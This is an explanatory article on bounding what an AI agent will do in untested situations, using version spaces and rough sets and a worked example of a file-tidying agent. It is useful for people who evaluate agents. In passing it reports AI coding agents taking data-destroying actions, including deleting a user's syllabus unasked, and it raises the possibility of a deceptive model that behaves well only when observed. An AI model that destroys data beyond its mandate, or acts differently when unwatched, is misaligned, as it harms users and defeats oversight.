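# Bounding what an AI agent will do in unseen states: lower and upper approximations from observed behaviour

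## Two ways to generalize from what an agent has been seen to do

An AI agent is a program that acts by itself, for example by editing files, sending messages or running commands, today usually under the control of a language model. Anyone deciding what an agent may do has to judge from its recorded behaviour in some situations what it would do in others. They can generalize in two ways. A conservative generalization includes only the situations in which the agent is certain to show a particular behaviour, based on the record and the evaluator's assumptions. A liberal generalization includes every situation in which the behaviour is still possible. If the assumptions are right, the situations in which the agent would actually show the behaviour include all of the conservative set and fall within the liberal one.

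Evaluators usually assume, without saying so, that a model's behaviour in the situations they have examined carries over to the others that matter. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "situation-generalization" and notes that most assessments of AI systems depend on it. The situations that matter are those where people might realistically deploy the agent and where it could do harm, and neither condition excludes many situations. The paper concludes that, on present evidence, generalizations wide enough to establish a broad tendency seem out of reach. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that how trained tendencies spread to new settings has repeatedly surprised researchers, and that their predictions still rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

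Both papers are about how hard it is to predict what a model will do. Computing two bounds is less ambitious, because the evaluator can answer "don't know" for any situation that falls between them. But the evaluator has to write down the assumptions.

### A file agent with sixteen states

A small invented example will serve throughout. An agent tidies files on someone's computer, and an observer records four yes/no features each time the agent comes to a file:

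- R: the user requested deletion.
- B: a backup exists.
- T: the file sits in a temporary folder.
- N: the run is unattended.

A state is a situation as these features describe it. Four yes/no features give 2⁴ = 16 states, each written as four digits in the order R, B, T, N. For instance, state 1110 is a requested deletion of a backed-up file in a temporary folder while somebody is watching.

The behaviour of interest is "deletes without asking". Its behaviour set consists of all the states in which the agent would do this, including states it has never been in. Nobody can look this set up. The evaluator has only a log with three entries:

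| State | Requested | Backup | Temporary | Unattended | Deletes without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1101 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0110 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Thirteen states remain. One of them, 0111, differs from the last entry in the table only in that nobody is watching.

The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the agent does the same thing every time it is in the same state, which language-model agents often do not. If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, one visit to 0110 without a deletion does not show that the agent never deletes there. The second is that the four features capture everything that affects the behaviour. Real agents can respond to features that nobody recorded. OpenAI reports in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that its Codex models were more likely to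 attempt data-destroying actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. None of R, B, T and N records such edits, so an observer with only those four features could see the agent delete a file in one run and leave one alone in another, in what looked like the same state.

The example is otherwise realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages and lost a year of constitutional law notes and a current syllabus, which he later recovered through Dropbox. Nobody had requested a deletion, a copy existed, and the files were not temporary. In the notation above, the state was therefore 0100 or 0101, depending on whether Baude was watching, and neither is in the file agent's log.

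### What the log settles by itself

Strictly, the log determines what the agent does only in the three states it records. A rule for the file agent is any complete assignment of "deletes" or "does not delete" to the 16 states, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each log entry fixes one state and halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves 2¹³ = 8,192. For any state outside the log, such as 0111, the agent deletes under exactly 4,096 of the remaining rules and does not delete under the other 4,096.

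More testing of the same kind does not help predict what the agent will do in untested states. Even if the evaluator watched the agent in 15 of the 16 states, two rules would fit the observations, and they would give different predictions for the sixteenth.

The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* describes the general case. With *m* yes/no features, a rule is a table of 2*ᵐ* entries. A set of *n* distinct observations fills in *n* of them, and the rest can take any value. The textbook concludes that learning requires a bias as well as data, meaning a prior reason to favour some rules over others. The most common bias is to prefer the simplest rule that fits, though which rule is simplest depends on the language used to write the rules.

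A preference for simplicity selects one rule even when others also fit the log. "The agent deletes when the user has requested it" is short and fits all three log entries, but so does "the agent deletes when the user has requested it or when nobody is watching". The rules differ at 0111, where the agent leaves the file alone under the first and deletes it under the second. An evaluator who adopted the shorter rule would not learn that the longer one was still possible. Safety researchers worry about this kind of difference. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, for example, mentions the possibility of a deceptively misaligned model that behaves well only under observation.

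To get bounds, the evaluator keeps every rule that fits and restricts the rules under consideration at the start. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the evaluator is willing to consider as descriptions of the agent. The members of the class that agree with the whole log form the version space. The definitions then run as follows:

- The lower approximation of the behaviour set contains a state if every rule in the version space has the agent show the behaviour there.
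- The upper approximation contains a state if at least one rule in the version space does.
- The gap contains the states that are in the upper approximation and not in the lower.

Suppose the class contains the agent's true rule (the realizable case) and the log has no errors. The true rule then agrees with every entry, so it is in the version space. In any state where every surviving rule has the agent delete, the true rule does too, so the lower approximation lies inside the behaviour set. In any state where the true rule has the agent delete, at least one surviving rule does, so the behaviour set lies inside the upper approximation. This argument for trusting the two bounds depends on realizability.

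An assumption is useful because it links states to one another. If the evaluator assumes that the agent acts the same whether or not anyone is watching, the 16 states fall into eight pairs that differ only in N, and the hypothesis class shrinks from 65,536 rules to 2⁸ = 256, of which 32 fit the log. The observation at 1110 now also applies to 1111, the one at 1101 to 1100, and the one at 0110 to 0111.

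| Assumption | Deletion certain | Deletion in the gap | Deletion ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 states | 13 states | 1 state |
| Attendance makes no difference | 4 states | 10 states | 2 states |

The gap shrank by three states without any new tests. This is progress only if the assumption is true. If the agent's actual rule is to delete on request or when unattended, the second row of the table makes the worst kind of error at 0111, ruling out a deletion that would happen. The error can't be detected from the three log entries. Observing the agent once at 0111 would expose it, because no rule in the class fits both a deletion there and no deletion at 0110.

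A small gap between the lower and upper bounds is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that we know what the agent will do. An evaluator can close the gap completely by making strong enough assumptions, such as allowing only one rule that fits the log. When the bounds are narrow, the hypothesis class deserves at least as much scrutiny as the log.

### Which bound is the cautious one

"Rely on the lower bound" sounds like the motto of a careful evaluator. Applied to the wrong set, it is reckless.

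Suppose the operator wants to be asked before every deletion, so that any unasked deletion counts as harm. (Few people would mind much at 1110, but it keeps the example simple.) The behaviour set is then the harmful set, and the safe set is its complement: all the states in which the agent would not delete without asking. A state is certainly safe when every rule in the version space keeps the agent from deleting there. That is the same as saying that no rule in the version space has it delete there, which means that the state lies outside the upper approximation of the harmful set. Possible safety works the same way with the other bound. Writing *S* for the set of all states:

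lower approximation of the safe set = *S* minus the upper approximation of the harmful set

upper approximation of the safe set = *S* minus the lower approximation of the harmful set

Both sets have the same gap, because a state that could be either harmful or safe is undecided for both.

In the table row where attendance makes no difference, deletion is certain in four states. An evaluator who relies on the lower bound of the *harmful* set would forbid those four and let the agent act in the other twelve, although deletion is still possible in ten of them. An evaluator who relies on the lower bound of the *safe* set would let the agent act in only two states, 0110 and 0111. Since both could say they used the lower bound, the phrase has to mean the lower bound on safety in a safety context. For a harmful behaviour, the evaluator finds that bound using the liberal generalization.

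For a wanted behaviour, such as stopping when told to, the roles are reversed. The evaluator needs the agent to show the behaviour, so a state qualifies only if stopping is certain there, and the relevant set is the lower approximation of the states in which the agent stops. This is consistent with the test for unwanted behaviour, because stopping is the absence of an unwanted behaviour, "carries on after the order to stop", and the states where that is ruled out are the same states where stopping is certain.

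The corresponding mistakes are also equivalent. "It has never deleted anything in a state like this" and "it has never failed to stop in a state like this" are both true of states that nobody has tested. Granting permission on either ground, meaning letting the agent act in those states without case-by-case review, treats untested states as safe. That may sometimes be a reasonable gamble, since a file agent permitted to act in only two states out of sixteen is fairly useless, and anyone choosing a permission rule has to weigh that drawback. But it is still a gamble, and describing the rule as a "lower bound" does not make it cautious.

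### Where the tools come from

Two lines of work, both published in 1982, supply ways to compute the bounds. Tom Mitchell's version spaces deal with uncertainty from too few observations, where several rules fit and the bounds enclose all of them. In Zdzisław Pawlak's rough sets, the uncertainty comes from too few features, so states that actually differ look alike in the record, as with the unrecorded user edits above. Neither man was writing about AI agents in today's sense, and the application to agents is recent and scattered across fields that use different terms.

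The most direct descendant of version spaces is in automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) applies version spaces to an agent's action model, which describes when each action is possible and what it changes. The learner keeps every model that fits the observed successes and failures of actions. A sound model, at one end of the range, allows only transitions that can really occur. Plans made with it always work, but it rules out many others that would also work. A complete model, at the other end, allows every transition that can occur and perhaps others. Its plans may fail, but if any plan really reaches the goal, the model allows one that does.

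Aineto and Scala call the sound end pessimistic and the complete end optimistic, which fits because a successful action is a wanted behaviour. For a harmful behaviour the labels swap, because the pessimistic assumption is then that the agent might delete wherever nothing rules it out. Their question also differs from an evaluator's. An action model describes what the agent *can* do in a state, and the file agent can delete in all sixteen states, but the evaluator wants to know in which of them it *would*.

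Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take up that second question with methods from causal inference. They assume a competent agent that picks the decision that looks best in its internal model of the world, and they ask what an outsider who sees only its behaviour can infer about its choices in a changed environment. They find that behaviour partly determines those choices. An observer can rule out a decision when a single alternative has a higher expected payoff in every internal model compatible with the data. As in the earlier test for harmful behaviour, a bad decision stays in the upper approximation if it might be the best choice in even one compatible model.

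## Version spaces: bounds from rules that fit every observation

An evaluator with a small hypothesis class can find the version space by listing every rule and crossing out those that disagree with the log. With more features, the list soon becomes too long. A fifth yes/no feature would increase the file agent's possible rules from 65,536 to more than four billion. Tom Mitchell's method finds the same version space by tracking only the most specific and most general rules that still fit. Mitchell described it in *Version Spaces* (1977) in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. In *Generalization as Search* (1982), he presented it as a general framework for learning from examples.

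### Ordering the rules

A rule accepts a state if the agent, following that rule, would delete in that state without asking. One rule is more general than another if it accepts every state the other accepts and others too. "R" (the agent deletes whenever the user has requested it) is more general than "R and B" (the agent deletes when the user has requested it and a backup exists). Neither "R" nor "B" is more general than the other, because each accepts states that the other rejects.

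The ordering becomes useful once the evaluator has picked a class of rules. Mitchell's standard example is the class of conjunctions, which require particular values of some features and ignore the rest. For each of the file agent's four features, a conjunction can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it. That gives 3⁴ = 81 rules, including the one that ignores all four features and so always deletes. Adding the rule "never deletes" makes 82. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Classification (Categorization)*, give the general count as 3ⁿ + 1 conjunctions over *n* yes/no features, out of 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules.

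A rule that fits the log belongs to the specific boundary if no more specific rule also fits, and to the general boundary if no more general rule also fits. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook, proves that the version space consists of exactly the rules on or between these boundaries.

Every rule between the boundaries fits all the observations. It is at least as general as some rule on the specific boundary, which accepts every recorded deletion, so it accepts them too. It is also at least as specific as some rule on the general boundary, which rejects every recorded non-deletion, so it rejects them too. Conversely, every rule that fits lies between the boundaries, at least in a finite class. If we repeatedly replace such a rule with a more general one that also fits, we eventually reach a rule on the general boundary. Replacing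 it with more specific rules leads to the specific boundary in the same way.

### Candidate elimination, step by step

Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm starts with "never" as the specific boundary and "always" as the general one, then updates the two boundaries after each observation.

If the agent shows the behaviour in the new state, the algorithm:

- drops every rule on the general boundary that rejects the state;
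- replaces every rule on the specific boundary that rejects the state with the smallest generalizations of it that accept the state, keeping only those that still lie below some rule on the general boundary.

If the agent does not show the behaviour in the observed state, the algorithm drops the rules on the specific boundary that accept the state. It narrows the rules on the general boundary that accept it just enough to exclude the state, and keeps only the narrowed rules that are at least as general as some rule on the specific boundary. In both cases, it then removes any new rule that is not among the most specific on the specific boundary or the most general on the general boundary.

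On the file agent's log, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Observation | Specific boundary | General boundary | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | never | always | 82 |
| 1110: deletes | R and B and T and not N | always | 16 |
| 1101: deletes | R and B | always | 4 |
| 0110: does not delete | R and B | R | 2 |

After the first deletion, the most specific rule is that the agent deletes only in that state. The second deletion happened outside a temporary folder and with nobody watching, so a conjunction that accepts both deletions cannot depend on T or N. The most specific rule is now "R and B".

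The non-deletion at 0110 then rules out "always". Four minimal changes would exclude that state: requiring R, not B, not T, or N. The last three would also exclude a deletion already in the log. The algorithm can eliminate them without rechecking the log, because "R" is the only one of the four that is more general than "R and B". The order of the observations doesn't affect the final version space.

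### Reading off the two bounds

The boundaries also make it quick to classify a state the agent has never been in. If every rule on the specific boundary accepts the state, every surviving rule does too, because each is at least as general as some rule on that boundary. The state is then in the lower approximation. If no rule on the general boundary accepts the state, no surviving rule does, and the state is outside the upper approximation.

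For the file agent this gives:

- deletion is certain in the four states with R and B true (1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111);
- deletion is possible in the eight states with R true, which form the upper approximation;
- the gap is the four states with R true and B false (1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011);
- deletion is ruled out in the eight states without a request.

A single observation anywhere in the gap closes it. If the agent deletes at 1000, for example, that rules out "R and B" and leaves only "R". If it doesn't delete there, that rules out "R".

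Such a clean result is partly luck. The textbook chapter's example uses six weather features to predict the days on which a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport. Four observations reduce 973 conjunctive rules to six. Counting the 96 possible kinds of day shows that those six rules agree on "yes" for only 8 and on "no" for 32, which leaves 56 undecided. Eliminating more than 99% of the rules still left more than half the states in the gap between the lower and upper bounds, so the number of hypotheses an evaluator has eliminated doesn't show how much is known about the agent.

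Aldo's days also show that a bound need not be a rule in the class. The general boundary has two members, "sunny" and "warm", so the upper approximation is every day that is sunny or warm, which no conjunction can describe.

For undecided days, the chapter suggests taking a majority vote among the surviving rules. If all rules were equally probable initially, the share voting "yes" is the probability of a "yes". On one sample day, two rules vote "yes" and four vote "no", so the forecast is that Aldo stays at home. When the behaviour is harmful, such a forecast is a poor basis for permission, because two of the six surviving rules still predict that the agent will cause harm.

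### All the generalization comes from the class

Without the restriction to conjunctions, candidate elimination only reproduces the earlier result that the log determines the agent's behaviour only in the three states it records. The specific boundary is "deletes at 1110 and 1101 and nowhere else", and the general boundary is "deletes everywhere except at 0110", so the upper approximation has 15 of the 16 states. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* calls this the futility of bias-free learning.

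So the log alone did not justify ruling out deletion at 0111; that also required assuming that the agent's rule was a conjunction. Disjunctions make this clearer. Under a disjunction, such as "R or N", the agent deletes when at least one of several conditions holds. There are also 82 disjunctions, counting "always" and "never".

| Rules considered | Number of rules | Fit the log | Deletion certain | Gap | Deletion ruled out |
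|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65,536 | 8,192 | 2 states | 13 states | 1 state |
| Conjunctions | 82 | 2 | 4 states | 4 states | 8 states |
| Disjunctions | 82 | 8 | 8 states | 7 states | 1 state |

If the rule is a disjunction, at least one condition that holds at 1110 must be sufficient for deletion. Those conditions are R, B, T and not N. The last three also hold at 0110, where the agent didn't delete, so R must be sufficient alone. Deletion is then certain in all eight states with a request, including the four that are in the gap under conjunctions. But seven states without a request, where deletion was ruled out under conjunctions, become undecided. The three log entries give no reason to prefer one class over the other.

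The textbook chapter defines a learner's inductive bias as the assumptions that would turn its conclusions into deductions. A learner that stores the log and answers only about logged states needs no bias. Candidate elimination assumes only realizability if it answers only when all surviving rules agree. A learner that applies the most specific fitting rule to every state also assumes that the agent does *not* show the behaviour wherever the log and the class leave the matter open. An evaluator who treats the lower approximation of a harmful set as a forecast makes this stronger assumption, perhaps without noticing.

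*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a similar case in which a program learns which articles a user reads. Articles again have four yes/no features, and only two conjunctions fit the five examples, "crime" and "crime and not local". The program therefore predicts that the user skips any article about music that isn't about crime, although the examples include no such article. If the user then reads one, no conjunction fits all the observations. The textbook calls the restriction to conjunctions a language bias, because it comes from what the rules can express. A preference for simple rules, by contrast, ranks rules without excluding any.

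### A false record

Suppose the agent's true rule is "R and B" and it deletes a file at 1100, but the logger misses the deletion and records "does not delete". Any conjunction that accepts both 1110 and 1101 has to ignore T and N, so it also accepts 1100. No conjunction fits all four entries, so this one false record leaves the version space empty and eliminates even the true rule.

An evaluator who finds an empty version space at least knows that something is wrong, but can't tell whether the log contains an error or the true rule is outside the class. If the agent follows "R or N", for example, a correctly recorded deletion at 0111 also leaves no conjunction that fits every observation.

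A false record inside the gap is worse, because nothing looks wrong afterwards. Suppose the true rule is "R" and the logger misses a deletion at 1000. The algorithm drops "R", keeps "R and B" and reports that it has converged. The evaluator then believes the agent never deletes without a backup. A correctly recorded deletion at 1001, 1010 or 1011 would expose the mistake by emptying the version space, but an evaluator who thinks the question is settled has little reason to collect more data.

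### Convergence on the wrong rule

The same thing can happen with a perfect log. Suppose the agent follows a fairly sensible rule and deletes on request unless there is no backup and nobody is watching. In the example's notation, this rule is "R and (B or not N)", which fits all three log entries but is not a conjunction.

The evaluator tests one state in the gap, 1011, where there is a request, no backup and nobody watching. The agent leaves the file alone, the evaluator records this correctly, and the version space converges on "R and B". The bounds now contain only four of the six states in which the agent actually deletes. They exclude 1000 and 1010, where there is a request but no backup and the agent deletes the file without asking. If deleting without asking is the harm to prevent, a permission based on these bounds would cover both states.

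If the evaluator had tested 1010 instead, the agent would have deleted the file and the version space would have converged on "R". That rule is also wrong, because it treats deletion as certain at 1001 and 1011. A single accurate test of the same agent therefore leads to one of two incompatible conclusions, depending on which state the evaluator picks.

The extra test also made the bounds worse. After three entries, the lower approximation had four states and the upper had eight, and the true set of six lay between them. The class lacked the true rule, but the gap was wide enough that the bounds still held. The textbook chapter states that a learner whose class lacks the true rule is certain to misclassify some states. That must be so once only one rule remains, since that rule isn't the true one, but while several remain, the bounds may still be right by accident.

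Convergence therefore shows that only one rule in the class fits the observations, but that rule may still be wrong. Checking the class requires tests in states that the bounds already mark as settled. After the test at 1011, twelve states are still untested, and only two of them (1000 and 1010) would reveal the error. Mitchell recommends testing states that about half the surviving rules accept, which is an efficient way to tell those rules apart, but no such states exist once only one rule is left. An evaluator therefore needs to choose some tests for a different reason, such as how much damage a wrong exclusion would do.

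### Tolerating noise, and what it costs

*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) replaces candidate elimination with set intersection. Each piece of information defines a set of acceptable rules, and the learner keeps the rules found in every set. The sets can come from any source, as long as boundaries can represent them. An ambiguous observation can define a larger set than a clear one, and background theory can define a set too. An evaluator could add a set based on a developer's documentation, but would then have to trust the documentation as much as the log.

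To handle false records, Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* adds the assumption that some small change to the description of any such record would make it correct. The learner then also keeps rules that miss a record by only a small amount.

This suits measurements in centimetres better than yes/no features, where the smallest possible change is to flip one feature. Suppose a rule may survive a record if it is right about that state or about any state that differs from it in one feature. Of the file agent's 82 conjunctions, 31 now survive the original three entries. One of them is "not R", the rule that the agent deletes only when *nobody* has requested it. It survives because it gives the right answer for each of the three records once R is flipped. Since "R" survives as well, no state is certain and none is ruled out, so the gap contains all 16 states. With a longer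 log or finer measurements the gap would widen less, but this tolerance always widens it.

Hong and Tseng (1997), in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data*, dropped the assumption that errors are small. Their algorithm counts the evidence each rule fits, keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring rules on each boundary, and discards the rest. On a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, it classified 96% correctly on average, which matched their figure for Hirsh's method. But the surviving rules are no longer guaranteed to enclose the true rule, because the algorithm may discard it. An average of 96% is good for a classifier, but an evaluator can't tell from it which states are safe.

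The algorithm has a setting that weights fitting the recorded positives against fitting the recorded negatives, which suits safety work. Loggers may well miss a deletion more often than they record one that didn't happen, so an evaluator could give the recorded deletions more weight.

Assigning probabilities to rules is another way to avoid discarding a rule because of a wrongly recorded observation. Norton and Hirsh (1992), in *Classifier Learning from Noisy Data as Probabilistic Evidence Combination*, used prior knowledge of how the errors arise to compute each rule's probability. In preliminary experiments, their method learned faster than C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, and the difference was statistically significant.

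Suppose the file agent follows one of the two surviving conjunctions, each equally likely, and one record in twenty is false. A recorded non-deletion at 1000 then makes "R and B" 19 times as probable as "R", whereas the strict method would have eliminated "R". A second non-deletion elsewhere in the gap, with an independent chance of error, raises the odds to 361 to 1. Neither bound is certain now, so the evaluator has to choose a probability at which to call a state safe. The odds also depend on the assumed error rate, and with one false record in five, the first observation gives odds of only 4 to 1.

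All three methods treat disagreement in the log as error, which can be a mistake for an AI agent. An agent that deletes in one run out of twenty in the same state produces the same log as a faultless agent with an unreliable logger. A noise-tolerant learner may therefore discard the deletion as noise, even though it is the event the evaluator most needed to notice. Two accurate records can also conflict because their states differ in a feature the log doesn't record. Rough sets, including a hybrid called rough version spaces, handle that case directly.

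### When the boundaries grow too large

Keeping only the boundaries saves work as long as the boundaries stay small. For conjunctions, the specific boundary never contains more than one rule. But the general boundary can grow exponentially with the number of observations when there are many features, an earlier result that Haussler (1989) recalls in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*.

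For example, suppose the agent deletes at 1111 but not at 0011 or 1100. To exclude 0011, a rule must require R or require B. To exclude 1100, it must require T or require N. The general boundary therefore holds four rules: "R and T", "R and N", "B and T", and "B and N". With 40 features split into 20 pairs, and one observed non-deletion for each pair with only that pair off, the boundary would hold 2²⁰ rules, or more than a million. For a harmful behaviour, the general boundary is the one that matters, because it gives the upper approximation.

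The evaluator doesn't need the general boundary. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, kept the specific boundary and replaced the general one with a list of the negative observations. For conjunctions over features like these, the running time then grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

Deletion is possible in a new state if some rule would still fit the observations had the agent also deleted there. If the agent had deleted at 1000, the most specific conjunction would widen from "R and B" to "R", which correctly rejects 0110, so deletion at 1000 is possible. If the agent had deleted at 0111, the conjunction would widen to "B", which wrongly accepts 0110. No conjunction fits, so deletion at 0111 is ruled out. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, Hirsh and colleagues (1997) generalized this test by reducing questions about version spaces to whether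 any rule in the class fits a given set of data. This works even where the boundaries would be infinite or undefined.

Finding a rule that fits every observation can itself be hard. Haussler studied scenes containing several objects, with rules such as "there is an object that is both large and shaded". A comparable rule for a file agent would be to delete whenever a folder contains a file that is both old and large. Even with only two objects per scene and only yes/no features, deciding whether any such rule fits the data is NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt. Haussler also constructed a set of 2*n* + 2 examples that 2ⁿ rules fit, none more general than another, so both boundaries contain the entire version space. The difficulty arises because it is ambiguous which object a condition refers to, and real folders usually contain far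 more than two files.

### Building a large class from small ones

An evaluator may want to predict more than a yes or no, for instance a whole sequence of actions. Version space algebra builds the class for such a problem out of simpler ones. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, developed it for SMARTedit, a text editor that learns a repetitive task by watching the user do it once or twice. The algebra has three operations:

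- A union allows rules from either of two classes.
- A join pairs a rule from one class with a rule from another, for example to predict two actions in a row.
- A transform converts a class's inputs and outputs so that a general-purpose class can serve a particular application.

Maintaining a union takes about as much work as maintaining its two parts separately. For a join, the work depends on whether the parts constrain each other. Suppose an evaluator uses conjunctions to predict both whether the file agent deletes and whether it then reports a deletion. There are 82² = 6,724 pairs of rules. If every deletion rule that fits the observations can be paired with every reporting rule that fits, the learner can maintain two separate version spaces, and the total work is the sum of the work for each. Otherwise it may have to store the pairs themselves, and the total grows with the product instead.

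Lau and colleagues let the designer declare the parts independent even when they aren't, which risks admitting impossible combinations, such as a paste with no cut before it. This shortcut is fairly harmless for an evaluator, because extra rules can enlarge the upper approximation and shrink the lower but can't remove the true rule from the version space. Hong and Tseng's algorithm deletes rules to save time, so it can remove the true rule.

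A more expressive class of rules also needs more observations. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* describes having a rich language of programs and learning from very few examples as directly conflicting goals. SMARTedit achieves both because its designers chose the component classes carefully for text editing, and because users can easily correct its mistakes. The editor displays its possible outputs in order of probability, and the user picks the right one. Someone who leaves an agent unattended can't correct it this way.

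The file agent shows the conflict on a small scale. An evaluator who can't decide between conjunctions and disjunctions can take their union, which has 154 distinct rules, nine of which fit the log. All nine predict deletion in four states and none predicts it in one, which leaves a gap of eleven states, compared with four for conjunctions alone. Unlike the conjunctions, the union includes "R or N", but it still leaves out "R and (B or not N)", the rule that caused the false convergence. An evaluator who keeps enlarging the class to include every such rule ends up with all 65,536 possible rules and a gap of thirteen states.

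## Rough sets: bounds from states that look alike

A larger class of rules doesn't help when the log leaves out a feature that the agent responds to. Suppose the file agent follows the rule from the false-convergence example, "R and (B or not N)", so it deletes on request unless there is no backup and nobody is watching, but the logger records only R and B. Eventually the log will contain two entries for a requested deletion without a backup, one where the agent deleted the file and one where it didn't. No rule about R and B fits both entries, so the version space is empty even if the class contains all 16 such rules.

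Pawlak's rough sets handle this case by grouping states with identical recorded features, then bounding the behaviour set with whole groups, without looking for a rule that fits.

### Granules and the two approximations

The construction starts from a universe of objects, here the sixteen states, and an indiscernibility relation, which links two states when they have the same value on every recorded feature. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets*, call a complete set of states linked in this way a granule. Every state belongs to exactly one. Write [*x*] for the granule of a state *x*, and *X* for the behaviour set. Then:

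- *x* is in the lower approximation if [*x*] ⊆ *X*, meaning that the agent shows the behaviour in every state of the granule;
- *x* is in the upper approximation if [*x*] ∩ *X* is not empty, meaning that the agent shows the behaviour in at least one of them;
- *x* is in the boundary region, or gap, if the granule contains states of both kinds.

With only R and B recorded, the file agent has four granules:

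| Requested | Backup | States in the granule | Deletes in | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 4 of 4 | lower approximation |
| yes | no | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 2 of 4 | boundary |
| no | yes | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 | 0 of 4 | outside the upper |
| no | no | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 | 0 of 4 | outside the upper |

The lower approximation has four states and the upper has eight. The agent really deletes in six states, which include all four in the lower approximation and are all in the upper. Conjunctions happened to give the same bounds after three log entries, with the same four states in the gap. That gap came from having too few observations, and one more closed it, though wrongly for this agent. Here the log may already cover all sixteen states many times, and more logs of the same kind would only repeat the conflict.

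*Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) gives a medical version. A clinic records only fever and cough for six patients. Two patients have a high fever and a cough, and one of them has flu while the other has a cold. Two more have a high fever without a cough, and both have flu. The lower approximation of the flu cases is the second pair, and the first pair is the boundary region. Recording the same two symptoms for a thousand more patients would not move the first pair out of the boundary region, but adding a blood test might.

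Rough set theory measures how tight the bounds are by their accuracy, the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper. For the file agent that is 4/8 = 0.5. If the logger also records N, the troublesome granule splits into an attended pair, where the agent deletes, and an unattended pair, where it doesn't. Both approximations then equal the true set of six states, and accuracy is 1. Other choices of feature do worse:

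| Features recorded | Granules | Lower approximation | Upper approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0 states | 16 states | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 states | 8 states | 0 |
| R, B | 4 | 4 states | 8 states | 0.5 |
| R, N | 4 | 4 states | 8 states | 0.5 |
| R, B, T | 8 | 4 states | 8 states | 0.5 |
| R, B, N | 8 | 6 states | 6 states | 1 |

Adding T to R and B doubles the number of granules without tightening the bounds, because this agent ignores temporary folders. A typical task in rough set theory, according to the introductory paper *Rough Set Theory with Applications to Data Mining*, is to find a minimal set of features that still identifies every concept. Here that set is R, B and N. An evaluator can find it only after observing the agent with all the features recorded, which makes the method less useful for deciding what to record.

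Accuracy is the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper, not the share of predictions that are correct. It changes when the evaluator asks about safety instead of harm. For the same agent, features and gap, the states where the agent does *not* delete have a lower approximation of eight states and an upper approximation of twelve, which gives an accuracy of 0.67. Accuracy is also zero whenever the lower approximation is empty, so recording R alone and recording B alone both give zero, although R rules out deletion in eight states and B in none. For a harmful behaviour, the number of states outside the upper approximation is more useful.

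### Combining behaviours and adding frequencies

Wong, Wang and Yao (2013), in *Interval Structure*, describe the lower approximation as the largest union of granules that fits inside the behaviour set, and the upper as the smallest union of granules that contains it. So these are the best bounds anyone can state in terms of the recorded features. They also list rules for combining behaviours, and two of those matter to an evaluator:

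upper approximation of (*A* or *B*) = upper approximation of *A*, together with upper approximation of *B*

lower approximation of (*A* or *B*) ⊇ lower approximation of *A*, together with lower approximation of *B*

The first rule lets an evaluator who worries about both unasked deletions and unasked emails examine them separately, because a state outside both upper approximations is also outside the upper approximation of the combined harm. The second rule is only an inclusion, because an agent may be certain to do one of two things even when neither is certain by itself. In the boundary granule, for example, the file agent always either deletes the file without asking or doesn't, but we can't tell which from the record.

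Wong and colleagues also prove that the two approximations bound how often the behaviour occurs. If the evaluator knows how often each granule comes up, the lower bound is the total frequency of the granules in the lower approximation, and the upper bound is the total for the upper approximation. Suppose 20% of the files that the agent meets are requested deletions with a backup, 10% are requested deletions without one, and nobody has asked for the rest to be deleted. The agent then deletes between 20% and 30% of files without asking. These bounds depend on the mix of work, so the evaluator would have to recalculate them for a new user.

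### What more features do, and what more runs do

If the log covers every state, recording an extra feature never loosens the bounds. Two states that agree on all the features, including the new one, also agree on the original features, so each new granule lies inside an old one. If the agent shows the behaviour throughout an old granule, it also does so throughout every new granule inside it. The lower approximation therefore keeps all its states and may gain more. If a new granule contains a state with the behaviour, so does the old granule around it, so the upper approximation gains no states and may lose some.

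New observations affect rough sets and version spaces differently. In a version space, a new observation can only remove rules. If every rule had the agent delete in some state, every remaining rule still does, so the lower approximation never loses a state. If no rule had the agent delete there, no remaining rule does, so the upper approximation never gains one. If the class is realizable and the log is accurate, both bounds also stay correct.

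A rough set computed from a log has no such protection. Its objects are the runs recorded so far, and a granule belongs to the lower approximation when all its recorded runs show the behaviour. Suppose the evaluator records R and B, and the first test of a requested deletion without a backup is at 1011, unattended. The agent leaves the file alone. The granule's only recorded run is a non-deletion, so the granule lies outside the upper approximation and deletion looks impossible in all four of its states. The next test is at 1010, with someone watching, and the agent deletes the file, which moves the granule into the boundary region. If the tests had come in the other order, the granule would have started in the lower approximation and then moved into the boundary region.

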